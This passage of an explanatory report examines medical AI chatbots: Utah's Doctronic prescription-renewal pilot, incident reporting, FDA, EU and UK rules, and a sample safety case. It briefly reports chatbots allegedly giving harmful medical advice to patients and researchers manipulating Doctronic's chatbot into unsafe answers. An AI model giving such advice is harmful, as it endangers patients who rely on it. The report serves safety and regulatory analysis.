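At the announcement, Bird quoted Altman as telling Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the benefits of the technology and for people's agency. She said the attorneys general refuse to accept that. Altman's argument has precedent, since societies accept some deaths from cars and surgery. But judging it for medical advice requires knowing how much harm occurs and how large the benefits are, and neither side has shown either.

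### Utah's prescription renewals

Winters and Wan had to carry out the chatbot's alleged advice themselves. Utah has gone further and allowed software to renew prescriptions. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, a US start-up, under a programme that relaxes some state rules for companies testing AI. A renewal has four steps:

1. The patient logs in and confirms that they are in Utah.
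2. The software retrieves their prescription history and lists the medicines it can renew. It cannot start a new one.
3. It asks the questions a doctor would ask before a renewal.
4. If the answers raise no concern, it sends the prescription to a pharmacy. If it is uncertain, it refers the case to a doctor.

The pilot began with about 190 common medicines for long-term conditions, at $4 a renewal. It excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and injections, which rules out most of the drugs that patients have the strongest motive to lie for. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the software decides alone. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI, so the company accepts a responsibility that OpenAI disclaims in its terms.

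Prescription history is a good way to check a patient's claim that a doctor once prescribed a drug, but whether to renew it depends more on what has changed since then. For example, a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure medicine, may have become pregnant or developed kidney failure since the last prescription. The drug can harm an unborn child and can be dangerous in people with failing kidneys.

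| What has changed | Would the prescription history show it? | Would the patient report it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another doctor has prescribed a drug that clashes with it | Usually | If they know the drug's name |
| They stopped taking it months ago | Only as a gap in collections | Perhaps not, from embarrassment |
| They take potassium supplements from a shop | No | Probably, if asked directly |
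| They are pregnant | No | Not if they don't know yet |
| Their kidneys are failing | No | Often not, because early kidney disease causes few symptoms |

In the last two rows, a patient could answer every question honestly and still get a dangerous renewal. A recent blood test or pregnancy test would reveal the danger. Human doctors also miss it when they approve a request without seeing the patient, which is common for routine renewals, so the fair comparison is with that practice and not with a full appointment. Waiting is risky too, because a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets may have a stroke.

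Doctronic supported its case with a comparison in which its software's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, or all but four. But urgent care is a different task from renewing a medicine, and agreement shows little about misleading input when the software and the clinicians work from the same account. The doctors' review of the first 250 renewals in a drug class has the same weakness. Even if they found no mistakes, the rule of three would allow an error rate of up to 1.2% in that class, and errors that a reviewer cannot see in the file could be more common. To find out how patients fare, the state would need to compare their hospital visits and later test results with those of similar patients whose doctors renewed the same drugs.

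The American Medical Association, the largest organisation of US doctors, objected that AI acting without a physician's input poses serious risks to patients and doctors. Outside security researchers have reported manipulating Doctronic's chatbot into giving unsafe answers. Utah has since approved another pilot, by Legion Health, for some psychiatric medicines. The patient's account matters even more with these medicines, because no blood test shows whether someone's depression has returned.

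### What a case can prove

A single well-documented case proves that a failure is possible. The bromide report does this for one kind of poisoning, and the Winters transcripts may do it for another kind of failure if they prove accurate and complete. Cases also show how a failure develops, which can suggest new tests. Most of the experiments described so far lasted between one message and about twenty exchanges. Winters alleges that ChatGPT gave him several hundred messages of bad advice over months, while storing facts about him and bringing his religious faith into its medical answers. A benchmark that gives the model a new patient each time cannot detect a mistake that develops over months.

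Invented symptoms did the most damage in the experiments with simulated patients, but they play no known part in the bromide, Winters or Wan cases. Their absence from these cases does not show that they are rare or harmless in real use. Someone harmed after lying to a chatbot has little reason to sue, and their family may never learn of the lie. Doctors writing a case report will not discover it either, unless a test contradicts the patient.

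The number of cases is very weak evidence of how often harm occurs. If one in a million of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week came to serious harm, there would be more than 15,000 victims a year. A handful of lawsuits would be equally compatible with that total and with a few dozen victims a year. Even a large number of complaints would not give the rate directly, because some people die of their illness despite good advice from a chatbot.

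A case also cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Winters says the doctors he saw for years largely dismissed his symptoms, and he had already turned to the internet before he used ChatGPT. Without it, he might have listened to his church and gone to hospital, or found advice on a forum to rest. Wan might have stopped her medicine on her own, perhaps more abruptly. Lawsuits also leave out people whom a chatbot persuaded to call an ambulance in time. Only a comparison between similar people with and without a chatbot can settle whether it does more harm than good, and the trials so far have mostly used invented cases or supervised patients.

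### Who collects reports, and what they miss

The AI Incident Database, a public website, collects published reports of harm involving AI. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group those that describe the same event. The entry for the bromide case holds five reports, so counting reports instead of incidents would count this patient five times. Its headline links ChatGPT's reported suggestion directly to the poisoning, although the doctors never saw the conversation. The database misses any harm that no journalist, lawyer or doctor has written about.

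Medical regulators run older reporting systems. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they learn that a medical device may have caused a death or serious injury. This requirement does not cover general chatbots that their makers do not sell as medical devices. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE, but the FDA warns that they cannot be used to calculate how often a device fails, because many events go unreported and nobody knows how many people used the device. Britain's Yellow Card scheme accepts reports about medicines and devices, including software.

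Hospitals record safety incidents, but mostly those in care they gave, so their records can miss harm from a chatbot used at home. A man who poisons himself at home with bromide is recorded as a case of bromide poisoning. If someone dies at home after a chatbot tells him that his chest pain is indigestion, his death certificate will record a heart attack.

Medical records can omit a chatbot's role even when the patient mentions it. In the Winters case, the patient told his doctors that ChatGPT was his main source of medical answers, but the doctor's note attributed his diagnosis to "the internet", while his occupational therapists' notes did name ChatGPT. Eichenberger and colleagues recommend that clinicians consider AI when they ask where patients get their health information. Asking a standard question about AI use on hospital admission, and another when people call poison centres, would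 take little effort and make it possible to count such cases.

The most useful missing record is the conversation. Without it, investigators cannot tell whether the patient left something out, the chatbot failed to ask, or the patient ignored a good answer. Each problem needs a different remedy. Patients can often export their own chats, and a reporting form could ask for them with the patient's consent. Companies, which hold the other conversations, could have clinicians mark the dangerous answers in a random sample of health conversations and publish the rate. Lawsuits and incident databases cannot provide this rate because they do not record the total number of conversations.

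## What regulators and health services ask for before use

Regulators and the hospitals that buy the software can demand evidence before anyone is harmed, whereas incident reports and lawsuits come afterwards. How much they demand depends mainly on what the maker says the product is for and who reads its advice. None of the US, EU or UK rules explicitly requires makers to test how the product handles false patient accounts.

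### Advice for clinicians and advice for patients

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency last revised on 29 January, explains the four conditions for the exemption:

1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a raw heart tracing.
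2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health care professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers fails the third condition and counts as a device. The FDA trusts clinicians more than patients or carers because clinicians can inspect the reasoning and apply their own judgement. It trusts them less when time is short, because people then over-rely on automated suggestions (automation bias). Software that checks electrocardiogram (ECG) reports and blood results for heart attacks is therefore a device even if only doctors see it. But the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on software that suggests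 a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values for a doctor to review.

The guidance recommends that such software list the inputs it needs and show the clinician any that are missing, corrupted or unexpected. This would reveal a blank answer about medicines but not an invented headache, which looks like any ordinary answer. A doctor could also follow the reasoning from an invented headache to meningitis and find no error. In the Madrid trial, doctors who never saw the software's wrong diagnosis often reached it themselves from the same conversation. The patient's protection is the clinician's chance to question and examine them, but none of the four conditions requires the clinician to do so.

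Consumer chatbots mostly fall outside these rules because their makers do not present them as diagnostic products. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are not currently under the FDA's purview. As a result, regulators require the least evidence for the products with the fewest checks on what patients report.

### An insulin app and its language model

In June 2026, the company UpDoc announced that the FDA had cleared what it calls the first medical software to use patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). But after the FDA published a discussion paper in August, a US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device based on generative AI.

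UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, and the rule for changing the dose. The patient reports blood sugar, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by voice or text. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc never mentions a language model. Both accounts may be defensible if the agency regards the conversation as a way of entering data and the device it cleared as a dose calculator.

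UpDoc's maker used the 510(k) route, which requires showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. It supplied software tests and studies showing that patients and clinicians could use the device safely. The 510(k) summary lists clinical studies as "Not applicable" and describes no test with false readings.

A patient who guesses his morning blood sugar instead of measuring it, and guesses too high, could get too much insulin and become dangerously ill. A linked glucose meter would prevent this, but the link is optional. The clinician's maximum dose gives some protection however wrong the patient's reports are. UpDoc's plan for future updates requires imported readings to match manually entered ones exactly. This check catches software errors, but not a wrong number typed by the patient.

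### Examining software as if it were a doctor

The FDA has begun to consider a broader approach in a discussion paper, which it published on 18 August and introduces in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on 19 October, and Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds. Formal policy could take months or years, according to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

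The FDA's discussion paper ranks software by how far it directs or takes action, and by how much harm a wrong output could do. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high even though it is only information, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies seek FDA authorisation. Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make such advice any less directive, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). This would weaken the disclaimers that chatbot makers now use as a defence, but only for products that count as devices, a question the FDA paper leaves open.

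The FDA suggests assessing these devices somewhat as doctors are assessed. A maker would first run large written tests in up to ten areas. Several of these come close to testing for misleading input, by checking whether the software asks follow-up questions, settles on a diagnosis too early, notices implausible values and resists emotional manipulation. In Innolitics' summary, none of the ten covers a plausible but false symptom.

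The maker would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. The paper lists five methods, from least to most rigorous:

- running the software on past patients' data
- running it silently beside real care
- interviews with trained actors
- clinicians' judgements of real cases
- a study that follows patients forward

The first two could expose false histories if researchers compared what patients said with later test results. Interviews with actors could do the same if some scripts had the actor hide or invent a symptom. Either change would cost little, and the FDA would only need to ask for it.

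### Europe and Britain

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the maker's stated purpose. Its Rule 11 classifies software that informs diagnosis or treatment by the worst harm a wrong decision could do. As worded, the rule puts a product that tells people with chest pain whether to go to hospital in class III, the highest, because a mistake could kill. An independent body must review every device above the lowest class, and class III devices normally need a clinical investigation in patients. Makers must also reduce the risk that lay users make errors in handling the device or interpreting its results. A maker could read this as covering a user who misremembers a date, but the regulation does not mention that case.

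The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, accuracy tests and human oversight. A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as software for triaging emergency patients, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside review, such as most medical devices. Article 15 comes closest to addressing misleading input. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. An invented symptom is arguably such an error. Whether the article will lead to tests of invented symptoms depends on the technical standards that set out its requirements in detail.

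Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, said in 2023 that a general language model whose maker claims no medical purpose is unlikely to be a medical device, while one that a company builds or adapts for medical use probably is. British rules still derive from older EU law, which lets makers of some diagnostic software declare for themselves that it complies. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in health care.

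The National Health Service in England applies the standard DCB0129 to companies that make health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. Both the company and the organisation must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, write a safety case and keep a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how serious and how likely each problem is, and what prevents it. A hospital must write its own safety case because software that is safe in one clinic may be dangerous in another that has no nurse on duty.

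| Rules | Evidence required | Nearest they come to misleading input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FDA, exempt software for clinicians | None before release | Showing the clinician missing or unexpected inputs |
| FDA, device cleared as equivalent to an older one | Software and usability tests, and clinical studies in some cases | The maker's own risk analysis |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Risk management and clinical evaluation, with outside review above the lowest class | Errors by lay users |
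| EU AI Act, from 2027 or 2028 | Risk management, accuracy tests, human oversight | Resilience to errors that arise from people |
| NHS standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Hazard log and safety case | Any hazard that the maker or hospital thinks of |

The NHS standards are the most useful for handling misleading patient input, because a safety officer who realises that patients may lie or forget can already record that hazard in the log. They are also the easiest to meet with weak evidence, because they set no minimum for what must support each entry.

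### A safety case for a chatbot that takes histories

A safety case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting, with evidence for each step. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. But an inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A good safety case therefore has to state what remains unproven.

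Suppose a clinic wants a chatbot to take medical histories from adults who have a visit booked within the next week. Staff have already sent obvious emergencies to hospital. The chatbot writes a summary for the clinician and does not give the patient a diagnosis.

The main claim is that no treatment follows from an unverified report. The main hazard is that an invented or omitted symptom changes the urgency. These do not match as well as they seem to. If the man with chest pain types "indigestion" and waits five days for his visit, nobody has treated him on a false report, so the claim holds, and he may still die. The safety case needs another claim, that nothing a patient tells the chatbot makes him wait longer. The hazard log entry might read:

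| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Hazard | The account makes the problem look less urgent than it is |
| Causes | The patient leaves out a symptom, denies an illness or names the wrong cause |
| Worst likely harm | Death from a missed emergency |
| Controls | Danger-sign questions for everyone; urgency can only go up; a nurse phones after any alert |
| Likelihood after controls | Unknown until tests measure it |
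| Owner | The clinic's clinical safety officer |

Five controls support the two claims, and a different kind of study could test each of them.

| Control | Evidence that could support it | What would remain unproved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chatbot cannot prescribe, order tests or cancel visits | Software tests that try to make it do so | Whether a later update changes this |
| The summary labels each fact as the patient's statement, and the clinician checks any fact that a treatment depends on | Supervised visits in which staff compare the summary with the record, examination and tests | Whether busy clinicians keep checking after months of accurate summaries |
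| Every patient gets the same danger-sign questions, whatever the complaint | Simulated patients who omit a sign, then volunteers who describe a case in their own words | How many ill people deny a danger sign when asked directly |
| An answer can bring a visit forward but never push it back | Software tests, and a count of earlier visits that found nothing urgent | Whether invented symptoms take early slots from sicker patients |
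| A nurse phones within minutes of an alert, and out of hours the chatbot gives the emergency number | Planted alerts at busy times | Whether patients answer the phone or follow the advice |

The rule that urgency can only go up is meant to treat invented and omitted symptoms differently. If a patient invents a symptom, the clinic has to make a phone call and perhaps offer an early appointment. If he omits one, he keeps the appointment he already had, so he is no worse off than without the chatbot unless its questions reassure him. After answering twenty health questions, he may assume that somebody would have called if anything were wrong. The clinic could test for this by asking patients afterwards what they would do if the pain came back that night.

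The third control is the hardest to prove from the clinic's own experience. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the clinic takes 20,000 histories a year, 1 patient in 500 has an emergency that staff missed, and a quarter of those patients leave out the danger sign at first. That makes 10 such patients a year. By the rule of three, the direct question would have to catch about 30 of them in a row to show that it misses no more than 1 in 10. That would take three years, and the clinic would have to find out what happened to every patient. Volunteers told to play patients and leave out a sign could supply 30 cases in a week, though they would not have a real patient's reasons for leaving it out.

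The Boston study could fill part of the second row because doctors saw every patient after the chat, but its researchers did not count false statements. The Kenyan trial supports none of the five controls because its software did not interact with patients. The clinic could still use that trial's design by giving the chatbot's summaries to some clinicians but not others, then comparing their patients' hospital admissions.

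### Trials, access or permission in stages

The Oxford study is a strong example for people who want trials before release, because no test without human participants would have revealed how much worse the models did once people used them. A trial is also much easier before release, because afterwards it is hard to find a comparison group that does not use the product, and few people record harm at home.

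Innolitics, a consultancy, argues against relying on trials because a study before release measures one version of the software in one population, and its cost can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. The consultancy's clients would benefit from lighter demands, but its point about versions is fair, since newer models had replaced those in the Oxford trial by the time it was published. Most makers also can't run trials large enough to detect deaths. But the Oxford trial needed only 1,298 people, because the failure it found was large. Makers could afford to test, for each major version, whether people understand the advice and act on it, and such a trial would catch a failure of that size.

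Other people argue that an imperfect chatbot may save the lives of patients who would otherwise get no care, and that each year of delay harms people whom nobody counts. Many young adults turn to AI partly because they have no regular provider or appointment, and in the NOHARM cases even the worst system was better than doing nothing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents companies that make these products, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a framework that is too strict or too lax risks delaying patients' access to useful tools.

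This argument is weak because it compares chatbots with no help at all. People without a doctor usually have a search engine, and in the Oxford trial participants who used other sources did at least as well as those who used chatbots. People without a doctor also have no clinician to correct their mistakes. The case for early access is therefore strongest for advice that does little harm if the patient's account is false, such as telling someone to go to hospital. It is weakest for reassurance, because a chatbot working from an incomplete account is most dangerous when it tells someone who cannot afford a doctor that an urgent problem can wait.

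A third group would widen permission in stages. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA's paper cites two studies that propose regulating AI through licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting. Medicine trains doctors this way, and it limits harm while regulators learn from real patients. Reuter (2026) reports in *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot* that the FDA already has a pilot called TEMPO, in which selected devices skip some requirements before release while their makers collect data from use. Utah's prescription pilot also works in stages.

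The comparison with a trainee doctor fails in two ways. Unlike a trainee, a model can be replaced overnight, and the new version may repeat one mistake with every patient who has the same complaint. A trainee's supervisor can also examine the patient. The monitoring methods in the FDA's paper are repeat testing, checks for declining performance, and clinicians' reviews of sampled conversations. Like the Boston supervisors, clinicians who read a conversation would miss a patient's false account if the resulting advice looked sensible. Monitoring could find these cases if the maker had to link conversations, with consent, to later diagnoses and hospital visits.

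Regulators may also lack the power to enforce the stages. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that the FDA's ideas for controlling products after release may require new legal authority, and the attorney Kayla Cristales told MedTech Dive that the agency may rely heavily on companies' own updates. A staged permit would need written conditions before the first patient. For example, a maker might have to follow 3,000 patients without a serious missed emergency before supervision ends, which would put the upper limit on the rate of such misses at 1 in 1,000. The permit would also have to state which result would send the product back a stage, and require the maker to restart the count after changing the model.
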